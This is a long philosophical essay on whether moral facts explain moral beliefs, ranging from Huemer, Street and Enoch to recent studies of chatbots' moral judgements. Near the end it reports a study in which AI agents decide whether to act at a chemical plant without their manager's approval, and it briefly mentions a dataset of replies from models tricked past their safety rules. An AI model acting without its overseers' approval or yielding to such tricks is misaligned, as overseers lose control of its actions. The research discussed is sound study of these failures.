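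He argues that neither genes nor culture can explain this trend. Values have changed much too quickly for natural selection to be the cause. For example, attitudes to race in the United States changed dramatically after the 1960s, and this was not because racists had started having fewer children. Culture can change quickly, but saying that people became liberal because their culture did doesn't explain why the culture became liberal. If slavery ended because it did not suit industrial economies, it would be a coincidence that democracy and votes for women spread during the same period, even though all these changes fit a single moral outlook.

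Huemer's own explanation is that in every society some people are a little less biased than their neighbours. They can see some of their society's mistakes but not the whole moral truth, because it is hard to think very differently from one's own culture. In the seventeenth century, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but thought nobody should tolerate atheists. Such reformers tend to reason better than their opponents and to have more influence, so they move opinion a short way towards the truth. The next generation starts from there. Once people had accepted Locke's view, it was easier to see that they should tolerate atheists too.

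On this view, the injustice of slavery helps to explain its abolition without having caused anything.

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So it was probable that people would come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So it was probable that people would abolish slavery.

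The first step is the hardest to support. History shows at most that moral beliefs have become more liberal, and this makes them more accurate only if liberalism is true. Lenman remarks that if people had increasingly come to like slavery, we would now see that as steady progress. Huemer could reply that liberalism seems plausible on reflection and conflicts with the biases we would expect evolution and culture to produce, such as favouring one's own group. That makes liberalism different from the mere prejudice of the age, but the reply relies on our finding liberalism plausible, and a sceptic will say we do so because we grew up with it.

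Societies can also come to share values without those values being objectively correct. Trade, empire and imitation spread the business suit to Tokyo, Lagos and São Paulo, and they can spread values too. Huemer charts the dates on which 49 countries abolished slavery, but if Brown is right about Britain's influence, these were not 49 independent decisions. The agreement is also incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, people who agree that capital punishment has no general deterrent value can still disagree about whether it is ever justified. Huemer can accept such disagreement because he expects convergence to take centuries, but that timescale makes his prediction difficult to refute.

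### Cofnas's rival explanation

Huemer leaves it to his opponents to find a better explanation. Nathan Cofnas offered one in *A Debunking Explanation for Moral Progress* (2020), where he argues that two processes made societies more liberal and that neither tends to lead people to moral truth. One is self-interest. Most people are not kings or slaveholders and do better when others treat them as equals, so many are drawn to liberal values. The other is that richer, more advanced societies are better at suppressing violence and make it easier for people to empathise with one another. Cofnas thinks we cannot trust empathy as a guide to objective moral truth because of how it evolved. He concludes that the convergence on liberalism does not by itself support either moral realism or its rivals.

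This largely answers Huemer's complaint about coincidence, because self-interest and empathy could have favoured democracy, votes for women and the end of torture all at once. Huemer considered the related idea that our genes make us liberal when we are well off and secure, and objected that past aristocrats were both and still oppressed everyone else. But aristocrats also had the most to lose from equality, so Cofnas can explain why they resisted it. Self-interest explains less when the people who made the decision did not gain from it. Few of the British people who petitioned against the slave trade stood to gain from ending it, and the parliaments that first gave women the vote consisted of men. Cofnas has to explain these cases mainly by empathy.

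Explaining a moral belief by empathy does not obviously discredit it. Someone who imagines what a flogging is like learns how much it hurts, and on Railton's account such facts are part of what makes flogging wrong. Empathy could then lead us to moral truths even if it evolved only because it helped our ancestors survive. A sceptic will answer that this argument assumes Railton's account is correct.

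The two explanations do differ about beings that have no power over us and for which we feel little sympathy, such as fish. Suppose reflective people began to give more weight to the interests of fish and gradually persuaded everyone else, although nobody profited and few people felt sympathy for fish. Cofnas's two processes would not explain that change, but Huemer's appeal to reformers might. If moral concern instead continues to extend only as far as self-interest and sympathy do, Cofnas's explanation will look better.

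## Must moral facts explain anything for us to know them?

Huemer thinks that people know by reason that slavery is unjust, as they know mathematical truths, so his view does not require injustice to have caused anyone's belief in it. Harman and Sturgeon, by contrast, both thought that whether moral facts help to explain what people think and do matters to whether anyone is justified in believing in such facts, though they disagreed about whether moral facts do help to explain this. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, states their shared premise as the rule that a person is justified in believing only claims about which judgements she makes and claims that are part of the best explanation of why she makes them.

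Harman would relax this rule for facts that reduce to explanatory ones, such as facts about the average American. Even the relaxed rule excludes the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in. Thomas Nagel objected in 1980 that using explanation as the test here begs the question. Someone who says you have a reason to visit your mother in hospital is telling you what counts in favour of going, not trying to explain anything that happened. Sturgeon replied that rejecting this test makes it harder to fit moral knowledge into anything like a causal theory of knowledge, which seems plausible in many other cases.

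### Dworkin's "morons"

Ronald Dworkin thought that the demand for explanation misunderstands what moral claims are. In *Truth in Morals*, a chapter of his book *Justice for Hedgehogs*, he mocks the idea that moral judgements need special particles, which he calls "morons", to make them true, as quarks make physical claims true. On his view, someone who wants to show that abortion is always wrong has to give moral arguments, and no discovery in physics could replace them. In a 2011 Carnegie Council talk about the book, also titled *Justice for Hedgehogs*, he says that we can make no sense of the claim that such particles exist, or of its denial.

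Dworkin accepts Harman's account of what causes moral beliefs. If you see a burglar climbing through a window, you can cite what you saw as a reason for the police to come, because the burglar caused you to see him. But Dworkin thinks it would be absurd to say that the wrongness of invading Iraq caused you to think the invasion wrong. Your convictions, education and experience caused that belief. To persuade someone who disagrees, you would have to argue that the suffering the war was bound to cause, or the poor intelligence behind it, made it wrong.

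He also thinks nobody can reject morality from outside it. A person who says morality is bunk because there is no God assumes that only a god could give us obligations, which is itself a moral view.

Dworkin is right that discovering moral particles would not settle what is wrong. If physicists found a particle that gathered around liars, we would still have to ask whether it was wrong to attract it. But Harman's standard doesn't require particles, since numbers meet it without being made of anything. He asked why we should trust the outlook that produces our moral judgements. Giving moral arguments for those judgements is not enough to answer him, because slaveholders also had moral arguments that satisfied them.

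Dworkin (1996) had defended a similar view in *Objectivity and Truth*, and the expressivist Simon Blackburn criticised it in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service. If "it is objectively true that slavery is wrong" means no more than "slavery is wrong", Blackburn can accept the first claim as well as the second. But he doubts that Dworkin meant only that, because Dworkin called his own view "full-blooded".

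### Enoch on deciding what to do

David Enoch tries to give a positive reason for believing in non-natural moral facts. He argues for normative truths in general, which are truths about what people ought to do or have reason to do. In his doctoral dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), he grants that we do not need irreducible normative truths to explain anything. He argues that we need them to deliberate, and that this is just as respectable a reason to believe in them. As Worsnip sets it out in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, the later version of the argument, from Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), goes roughly as follows.

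1. If something is indispensable to a project that we cannot rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. We cannot rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

Suppose Maria is deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ailing father. She wants to know which choice she has more reason to make, not to predict what she will do or measure which of her desires is stronger. If she thought that question had no answer, she would have little reason to keep thinking about it.

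Enoch compares this with our reason for believing in electrons, which is that our best explanations mention them. But our best explanations might not be true, so we can ask what entitles us to rely on them. He answers that we cannot rationally give up trying to explain things, and that we can succeed only by relying on the best explanations we can find. If that is a good enough reason to believe in electrons, he thinks, the needs of deliberation are a good enough reason to believe in normative truths.

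McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, object that needing a belief is different from having evidence for it. They imagine that Hallie has taken a drug that lets her believe whatever she chooses. A tone-deaf demon sings to her and threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. Hallie ought to believe this, but she has no evidence that it is true. Similarly, Maria may need to believe that one choice is better supported by reasons, even though there might be no such reasons. Enoch can reply that our trust in explanation also rests on a need, so the objection threatens our belief in electrons too. McPherson and Plunkett reject his account of that trust because they think whatever justifies a belief must have some positive connection with truth.

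Worsnip is willing to grant Enoch's account of why we may rely on explanation, but thinks it doesn't extend to deliberation. People who explain things are constantly inferring that the best explanation is true, so they cannot do without that inference. Maria, by contrast, never reasons that because deliberation presupposes normative truths, there must be some. Only philosophers reason that way, and Maria could decide just as easily if they stopped. So even if she needs normative truths, she does not need the inference that is supposed to justify belief in them.

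One could avoid Worsnip's objection by saying that Maria needs to trust her intuitions about what matters, which she certainly uses. McPherson and Plunkett reconstruct Enoch's argument in roughly this way. But Hallie's case still counts against this version, because Maria's need to trust her intuitions does not make them more likely to be true.

Justin Clarke-Doane doubts that normative facts could give Maria what she is looking for. He argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing what we in fact ought to do does not settle what to do. If so, Maria could learn that she ought to stay and still have to decide whether to stay. That sounds odd if "ought" expresses her decision, but less odd if it describes a fact that holds whatever she cares about, which is the kind of fact Enoch believes in.

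### Does the demand for explanation defeat itself?

Pust attacks the rule that we should believe only in what explains our judgements by applying it to itself. The rule is a claim about what people are justified in believing, not a report of anyone's judgement, and it seems no more useful than a moral claim for explaining why anyone thinks anything. Harman's education and temperament could explain why he found it attractive, just as the bystander's upbringing explains why she disapproves of burning cats. So if the rule is true, nobody is justified in believing it. This shows that nobody can consistently rely on the rule to argue against the existence of moral facts, though Pust recognises that it doesn't show that the rule is false or that moral facts exist.

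It is also hard to see what else could support the rule. Defending it on the grounds that it seems obviously true, or that it fits our opinions about which beliefs are justified, would treat the content of an intuition as evidence, and the rule counts only the fact that someone had the intuition. Our judgments about particular cases do not clearly favour the rule either. We think people are justified in believing that there is a dog in the garden, and the dog explains their belief. But we are at least as sure that they are justified in believing that it is wrong to torture people for fun.

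Pust argues that Sturgeon faces a similar problem. Sturgeon's defence of moral explanations relies on supervenience, but supervenience does not seem to explain anyone's judgements. So by the standard Sturgeon accepted, he was not entitled to rely on it.

Harman could reply that facts about justification are reducible. Perhaps a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, which psychologists can study. His rule would then be exempt in the same way as claims about the average American. Pust expects that anyone who finds such a role for the rule will have to allow an equally plausible one for moral claims. That may not follow, because people agree much more about what makes a process reliable than about what makes an act wrong.

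Moral beliefs may also differ in a relevant way from other beliefs about what we should think or do. Woods (2016) argues in *Mathematics, Morality, and Self-Effacement* that mathematical, logical and normative beliefs are insulated from a form of Harman's argument, but that moral beliefs are not. If he is right, a sceptic could keep her standards of good reasoning and still have to worry about her belief that some acts are wrong.

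In *Making Sense of Explanatory Objections to Moral Realism*, Elizabeth Tropman considers several reasons for demanding that moral facts explain something, such as that facts which explain nothing are unknowable, not objective, or not facts at all. She concludes that none of these reasons reveals a special problem for realism. She then gives her own account of why explanation matters to realism, and thinks that realists may be able to meet the demand if it is properly understood.

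Tilley is wary of philosophers who dismiss sceptical challenges as confused, and thinks they usually fail to prove the confusion. He also distinguishes a stricter and a looser version of the demand. The stricter version requires the wrongness of Albert's act to explain someone's belief that this act was wrong. The looser version is easier to meet because the wrongness could instead explain a different moral belief, such as Jane's belief that Albert ought to be punished. But a sceptic will say that Albert's cruelty and Jane's outlook explain that belief as well.

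### Would it be a coincidence if our moral beliefs were true?

Even if Pust has refuted the general rule, a belief can lose its credibility when we learn where it came from. Sinclair repeats an example from the expressivist Allan Gibbard. Suppose we learned that scientists made up the theory of evolution because they dimly realised it would give them the cultural role of priests, and that the supposed traces of evolution had nothing to do with it. We would stop believing the theory. It could still be true, but only by an extraordinary stroke of luck.

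In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that moral realists must either accept that most of our moral beliefs are probably false or give a bad scientific explanation of why they are true. By realism she means the view that some truths about value do not depend on any of our attitudes.

Street begins with evolution. Animals that attacked their young left fewer descendants than animals that fed them, and people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If we had evolved like lions, males might often have felt called upon to kill other males' offspring, and females might not have held it against them. Street thinks natural selection shaped basic tendencies, some of which we share with chimpanzees, and that these in turn shaped our judgements, rather than that anyone inherits a moral principle. She calls the details speculative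 and says her argument is conditional on a rough outline of this kind.

Realists then have to say whether natural selection had anything to do with the moral truth. If it did not, Street argues, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. We test each moral judgement against others, so if most of our moral judgements are mistaken, thinking carefully will not bring us any closer to the truth.

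Realists might instead say that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. Noticing fires and predators helped people avoid being burned or eaten, but a non-natural moral truth could not have harmed them in these ways. Her explanation also covers the common tendency to favour one's own group, which many people now think is mistaken. A realist can hardly say that people acquired this tendency by recognising that it was right.

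Street's solution is to give up realism. If truths about value depend on our attitudes, it is no surprise that the attitudes evolution gave us fit those truths.

Naturalists have a better answer than non-naturalists, because natural facts can affect people. Boyd, for example, can say that our ancestors needed to recognise hunger and loneliness in one another. Street replies that a naturalist realist must still explain how we could have found out which natural facts are the moral ones, since the realist holds that this does not depend on our attitudes. Railton's account of what is good for a person avoids the dilemma because it makes a person's good depend on what she would want if fully informed, so Street does not count it as realist. On his account, if Ann's fully informed self stopped wanting her to live long, a long life would stop being good for her.

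### The third-factor reply

Two strangers' watches may show the same time, even though neither affects the other, because both strangers set them by the same radio signal. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) uses this kind of explanation to answer the worry about coincidence, which he considers the most serious form of the challenge to realist knowledge. As the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains, survival is at least somewhat good, and evolution tended to give our ancestors beliefs about value that helped them survive. It therefore tended to make them think that things which promote survival are good, and by and large they are.

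This explanation assumes that survival is good, which is the kind of belief that Street has called into question. Enoch's defenders can reply that we can't explain why any of our faculties are reliable without relying on some of them. A biologist who explains how eyes evolved relies on what she and others have seen. But using our eyes has also taught us where they go wrong, such as when a straight stick looks bent in water.

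Another weakness of the reply is that creatures with very different values could use it too. Street mentions the possible judgement that we have a reason to scream at anything purple. Suppose evolution had given some creatures this belief because the purple animals on their planet were dangerous and easily scared off. One of their philosophers could assume that purple things do call for screaming, note that evolution had made everyone think so, and conclude that the creatures were reliable judges of when to scream. We would not find this argument reassuring. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, also reject replies of this kind, which try to explain our reliability without claiming that moral facts explain our beliefs.

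Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, gives a more cautious defence. He takes a single normative claim and argues that realists can answer Street whether the claim is true or false, and that evolution therefore adds nothing to their existing worries about knowledge. This fits the case of the purple animals. We think those creatures are mistaken because we reject their values, not because of anything we know about how they evolved.

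### What exactly has the debunker shown?

Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, thinks the debate has conflated the challenge of justifying our moral beliefs with the challenge of explaining why they are reliable. Harman's contrast between ethics and mathematics bears on the first challenge. But non-naturalists already accept the contrast and think we can justify moral beliefs in some other way.

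It is less clear that Harman's point bears on reliability. Suppose arithmetic is part of every good scientific explanation, including the explanation of why people believe 7+5=12. It would still be mysterious how our beliefs came to match the facts about numbers, which have no effect on our brains. So the facts' being part of the explanation of our beliefs isn't enough to explain how those beliefs could be reliable, and Clarke-Doane asks why anyone should think it necessary.

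One possible answer is that a belief the facts do not explain could easily have been false. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) discuss the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Roughly, a belief is safe if we could not easily have been mistaken, and sensitive if we would have believed something else had the facts been different. The belief that it is wrong to torture people for fun seems to pass both tests. Most realists think it could not have been false, and if evolution made it almost inevitable that we would believe it, we could not easily have believed anything else. Street's account of evolution might therefore make the belief look more secure.

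This seems too easy. Suppose a man asks a machine whether 1,009 is prime, and it prints "prime". He then learns that a jammed gear makes the machine print "prime" whatever anyone asks it. 1,009 is necessarily prime, and the machine could not easily have printed anything else, yet he should clearly stop relying on it. Clarke-Doane and Baras could answer that he might easily have asked about 1,010 and got a false answer, so his way of forming beliefs was not safe.

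If that answer is right, the debunker needs to show that our way of forming moral beliefs could easily have led us to false ones. The history of slavery is better evidence of this than the fact that moral truths explain nothing. For thousands of years, people with minds much like ours accepted slavery, so human moral thinking can evidently go badly wrong. But because this argument assumes that slavery was wrong, it gives us a reason to be cautious about our moral beliefs, not to give them all up.

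### How expressivists keep moral explanations

If people can know only what helps to explain their beliefs, expressivists seem to have a problem, because they think there is no moral reality for our judgements to respond to. Sinclair argues that they can't just drop moral explanations, since they would then have to drop talk of moral knowledge too. They also can't always replace the moral fact with a belief about it, as the case of Brian and his decent parents showed.

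Sinclair's solution is to treat moral explanations as programme explanations. A woman who says that injustice caused the revolution of 1917 condemns how the authorities treated the workers. She also implies that something she condemns in that treatment, such as low pay or brutal policing, led the workers to revolt, and that they would probably have revolted if the mistreatment had taken another form. An expressivist can accept all of this without supposing that injustice is a further property of what happened.

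Realists therefore cannot support their view just by pointing out that people give moral explanations and learn from them, because expressivists expect this too. Imagine a landowner who agrees with the woman about the wages, the police and the revolt, but denies that any of it was unjust. A realist will say that one of them is mistaken about a fact, and an expressivist will say that they have different attitudes. Nothing that happened in 1917 could show which description is correct.

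### Finding an error by argument

Dworkin and Enoch both think that people can make moral mistakes and discover them. But if moral facts have no effects, people can't detect these mistakes by measurement and have to find them by argument.

Suppose a hospital committee gives donated kidneys first to patients with young children, and records how long each patient waits and how long each one lives. A member points out that the committee refuses to rank patients by income because it doesn't want to judge whose life matters more, and that ranking them by whether they have children seems to make that same judgment. The others may decide that their rule was unfair, or they may reply that children need their parents, which is a different kind of reason from wealth. Records can show what happens to children whose parents die, but not how much weight the committee should give to it.

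Patients without children might complain. On Railton's view, the unfairness could cause their discontent, which would make it a failure signal. On Dworkin's or Enoch's view, the unfairness does not explain the complaints, so the committee would have to judge whether the patients had given a good argument. It would rely on its own moral beliefs, and might dismiss a good argument if those beliefs were mistaken in the same way as the rule. If nobody complained or thought of the comparison with income, nothing in the records would prompt the committee to look for a mistake.

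## Is an AI system's moral judgement evidence of anything beyond its training?

Suppose someone types the story of Albert and the cat into a chatbot, asks whether Albert did anything wrong, and gets the answer that he did. Harman asked whether we need the wrongness of Albert's act to explain why Jane disapproved of it. We can ask the same about the chatbot's answer.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that engineers usually train in two stages. They first adjust it until it predicts the next word well across an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it, often by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that language models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word usage in their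 training text. Many people have written that it is cruel to hurt animals for fun, and few raters would prefer an answer that praised Albert. The training therefore seems to explain the chatbot's answer whether or not Albert acted wrongly.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly describes the ethics of current AI systems as an extension of their designers' ethics. Lu thinks an AI system would have an ethics of its own only if it could work out its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. But Harman's challenge would still apply to such a system's moral judgements, because people can do all of these things and Harman thought that their psychology explains their moral judgements.

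### How a fact could reach a model through text

If you ask a chatbot for the boiling point of water at sea level, it will answer 100°C. Its training explains this answer as completely as it explains the one about Albert. Yet the answer is good evidence about water, because people measured the boiling point and wrote it down. The fact reached the model through its training, so the two don't compete as explanations of the answer.

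A naturalist can say the same about wrongness. Slavery frustrated the interests of slaves, some of them escaped and described it, and their books persuaded other people to write against it. If the injustice of slavery helped to produce this writing, it also helped to produce a chatbot's answer that slavery is unjust. So we can't dismiss the answer just by pointing to the chatbot's training. We have to ask what explains the text it was trained on, which brings us back to Harman and Sturgeon's disagreement over whether moral facts help explain people's moral judgements.

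Even if the naturalist is right, the chatbot's answer is second-hand evidence, and the text it was trained on leaves a lot out. Railton's feedback works only if those who suffer an injustice can react to it. For the injustice to influence a language model, somebody must also write about it. Animals leave no writing, and most slaves in the Americas could not read or write, whereas slaveholders left letters, sermons and account books.

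A model can learn errors in the same way. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models judge people's character from their faces, as humans do. When the models judged competence, their bias appeared to be stronger than that of humans. If writers often associate a certain kind of face with competence, a model can learn the association even when it is false.

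### Debunking a model's values

Debunking arguments, such as Street's, challenge beliefs by pointing to where they came from. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) compare these arguments to discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Dale and Saad then ask what such arguments mean for AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems act on appropriate values. If natural selection gave us some of our values without regard to moral truth, engineers who align an AI system with human values may pass on our mistakes.

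We might try to avoid this by telling the system to act on the true moral theory, whatever that is. Dale and Saad reply that the most ambitious debunking arguments, which target all our values, also undermine the judgement that we should give this instruction. But they consider these arguments less plausible than arguments against particular values, such as the tendency to favour our own species. Even a good argument against a particular value could have bad effects. An AI system that gave up favouring humans because that tendency has tribal origins might also give up the belief that friends and family matter.

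Dale and Saad discuss human values, but we can extend their argument to language models' moral answers. These may be unreliable because the people who wrote the training text were mistaken, or because the training distorted what they wrote.

Language models' moral judgements look more promising as evidence if moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as Harman and Street believe, because training text records those attitudes. But on many such views, moral facts depend on the attitudes people would have if they were better informed. Dale and Saad imagine someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong, although people who reflected with full information would drop this belief because of how it evolved. A model that reproduced what people write about wasting food would then be wrong.

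### Running the same case again

Sturgeon could only imagine what people would have thought if an act had not been wrong. With a language model, a researcher can change one detail of a story and ask again, thousands of times, and the model won't remember the earlier versions. The researcher can remove the cruelty, for example, or change something that surely doesn't matter, such as the order of the possible answers.

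*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies comparing models with people. In the first, four models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in the dilemmas about helping others about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing.

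The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. For example, they might say "no" both to a user who asks whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and to one who asks whether to stay in the meeting rather than help. With everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, such rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. The shift for the models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

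The fourth study looked for the source of these biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while a version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments showed neither. So fine-tuning for chatbots probably produced the biases, and nobody would suggest that it did so by making the models more responsive to moral facts. The researchers found by experiment something close to Dale and Saad's pill.

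Language models' tendency to say "no" may have little to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes models favouring "no", whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

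Newer models have similar problems. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials with ten models and twenty dilemmas. A model's "no" may reflect opposition to what the question describes, or a bias towards the word "no", towards the option in a certain position, or towards rejecting things in general. To separate these influences, Huang switched between "approve" and "oppose", reversed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

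Huang measured each pull on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, meaning it answered "no" almost regardless of which course of action "no" favoured. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same test, but with neutral labels it showed a pull of +0.42 towards affirmative verdicts, whatever they were about. Extended reasoning brought Sonnet 4.5's overall score 0.70 closer to zero, but some pulls in other models remained.

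Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the responses. The models committed to one course of action in 97.5 per cent of responses. These decisions mostly matched the same models' ratings of how acceptable each course was (the median correlation was 0.87). So the models seem to have fairly stable positions on these dilemmas, which researchers can identify even though a yes-or-no question can hide them. Huang grants that a coherent position does not amount to moral competence.

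Other changes in presentation also affect models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, about what we would expect from asking the same question twice. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent. When the researchers gave the models a post without asking for a verdict, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent.

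The most extreme result comes from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which tested nine models as agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In one of its three scenarios, an agent detects a leak at a chemical plant and must decide whether to intervene without its manager's approval. In the largest shift across the scenarios, paraphrasing the situation without altering the stakes changed how often a model took the action in question by 99 percentage points. A decision that depends this much on wording is almost no evidence of what the agent ought to do.

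### Which differences should matter?

A model has clearly gone wrong if it both approves and disapproves of the same act in the same circumstances. Most of the other findings count as errors only if we already know which features of a case matter morally. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die would expect a good adviser to favour inaction in some dilemmas. That view doesn't fully justify the answers Cheung and colleagues got from the models they tested, which favoured inaction even when acting would have broken no moral rule. But we can't call a preference for inaction a bias without taking a view on a moral question.

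In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant stories made a small Llama model over 30 per cent less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change when it judged other people's behaviour. The researchers left out stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. That was sensible, but deciding which stories were irrelevant required a moral judgement.

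It can be hard to tell whether rewording a dilemma changes the morally relevant facts. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's examples, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When they replaced his question with the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A man who is sure he should interfere may be more overbearing than one who has doubts, so the change of verdict may be justified even though the events are the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a change in point of view can affect how responsible someone seems.

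Xu, Zhu and Yan varied people's protected attributes in four kinds of dilemma and found significant biases in all nine models they tested. The open-source models showed a stronger preference for marginalised groups. Someone who thinks rescuers should ignore group membership will call this preference an error, but someone who thinks disadvantaged people have a stronger claim to help may not.

Libert and colleagues try to avoid such disputes by testing only whether a model's behaviour is coherent. Its decisions should stay the same when someone rewords the case, should not switch back and forth as the stakes rise, and should not be close to random. It should also never choose an option if everyone affected prefers another and the authorities explicitly permit the other option. Libert and colleagues describe this last requirement as their only moral commitment. But a paraphrase is a fair test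 only if it preserves everything morally relevant, and somebody has to decide what that is. A model could also be coherent and still be wrong. If it always advised returning runaway slaves to their owners, however badly the owners treated them, it would pass the first three tests.

### Whose judgement supplies the label?

Researchers who try to train models to find and fix moral errors need examples of such errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, trained small models to classify replies as morally acceptable or unacceptable and to rewrite the unacceptable ones. They used four sets of examples, each with a different source for its standard of moral error.

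| Examples | What counts as an error | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | A reply that conflicts with a value such as care or loyalty | People who annotated the conversations |
| Toxic text | Insults, threats and similar language | A program that scores toxicity |
| Questions about stereotypes | Guessing from someone's gender, nationality or disability | The designers of the test, with GPT-4.1 marking the answers |
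| Replies from models that users had tricked into ignoring their safety rules | Harmful content | A GPT model |

Chen and colleagues wanted the models to learn why a reply was wrong, not just to react to offensive words, so they had another language model write explanations for the training data. For the conversations, they gave this model the annotators' verdict and asked it to explain why, but never asked it whether the annotators had made a mistake.

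The training worked well by the standards in the table. In one comparison, the smallest model removed the harmful content from 57.4 per cent of the tricked models' replies when the researchers simply asked it to, and from 90 per cent after they trained it. Most people would probably agree with most of these labels. Answers to the questions about stereotypes can also be checked without relying on anyone's moral views. If someone asks which of two people is good at maths and gives no relevant information, answering "Thomas" is a mistake in reasoning, whether or not it is also a moral one.

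In most other cases, a high score shows only that the model agrees with whoever supplied the labels. If slaveholders in Virginia in 1850 had labelled the examples, a model could have got the same score by learning to remove criticism of slavery from its replies. To show that a model had detected a moral error, we would need some reason to trust the labels other than the model's success in matching them.

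### When several models agree

One might hope to do better by asking several models and trusting whatever they agree on. This can work with witnesses. Suppose there is an even chance that an act was wrong, and that each of three witnesses has an 80 per cent chance of judging it correctly. If they judge independently and all say it was wrong, the probability that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 0.985.

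But if two of them merely repeat what the first one said, the probability is still only 0.8.

Language models fall somewhere between these extremes. Pairs of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models agreed on 63.4 to 77.3 per cent of the posts, so the models were not simply repeating one another. But companies train their models on much of the same text and fine-tune them for similar purposes, so agreement often has an explanation unrelated to whether the verdict is true. The four models in Cheung and colleagues' first study all preferred inaction, but their agreement gives us little reason to prefer it too. Disagreement can be more informative, because if one model blames the narrator of a story and another says he did nothing wrong, at least one is mistaken, assuming there is a moral fact that doesn't depend on whose standards we use.

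Agreement between models would be better evidence if they had learned from different sources or reasoned in different ways. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for conclusions that very different AI systems share. The post also describes the researcher Carl Shulman's proposal for deciding which of the systems' methods to trust.

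### Shulman's proposal

Shulman proposes that we use questions we can check to choose a method for answering questions we can't.

1. Train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. For example, one might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles.
2. Test them on questions with answers we can check, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
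3. Find out which ways of reasoning do best.
4. Ask the most successful systems about morality and other questions we cannot check, and trust their answers.

This addresses the problem that Ana and Ben had no independent way to check each other's moral judgement. The winning AI system would have an excellent record that people could confirm without relying on any moral views. But that record would be in subjects other than morality, and a system that excels in those may still judge moral questions poorly.

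Bentham's Bulldog raises the objection that getting moral questions right may require the right starting intuitions. Two AI systems could be equally good at physics and forecasting but start from different moral intuitions, one that only pleasure and pain matter, and the other that nobody may kill one person to save others. Both could reason without error about Harman's patient in Room 306 and reach opposite conclusions. Their scores on the checkable questions would be identical, so we couldn't use Shulman's test to decide which to believe.

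Bentham's Bulldog replies that whatever makes an AI system superintelligent might also give it better intuitions. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably would not. Being good with numbers would certainly let it estimate how many people an earthquake had killed better than we can, but that skill doesn't settle whether we may kill one person to save five.

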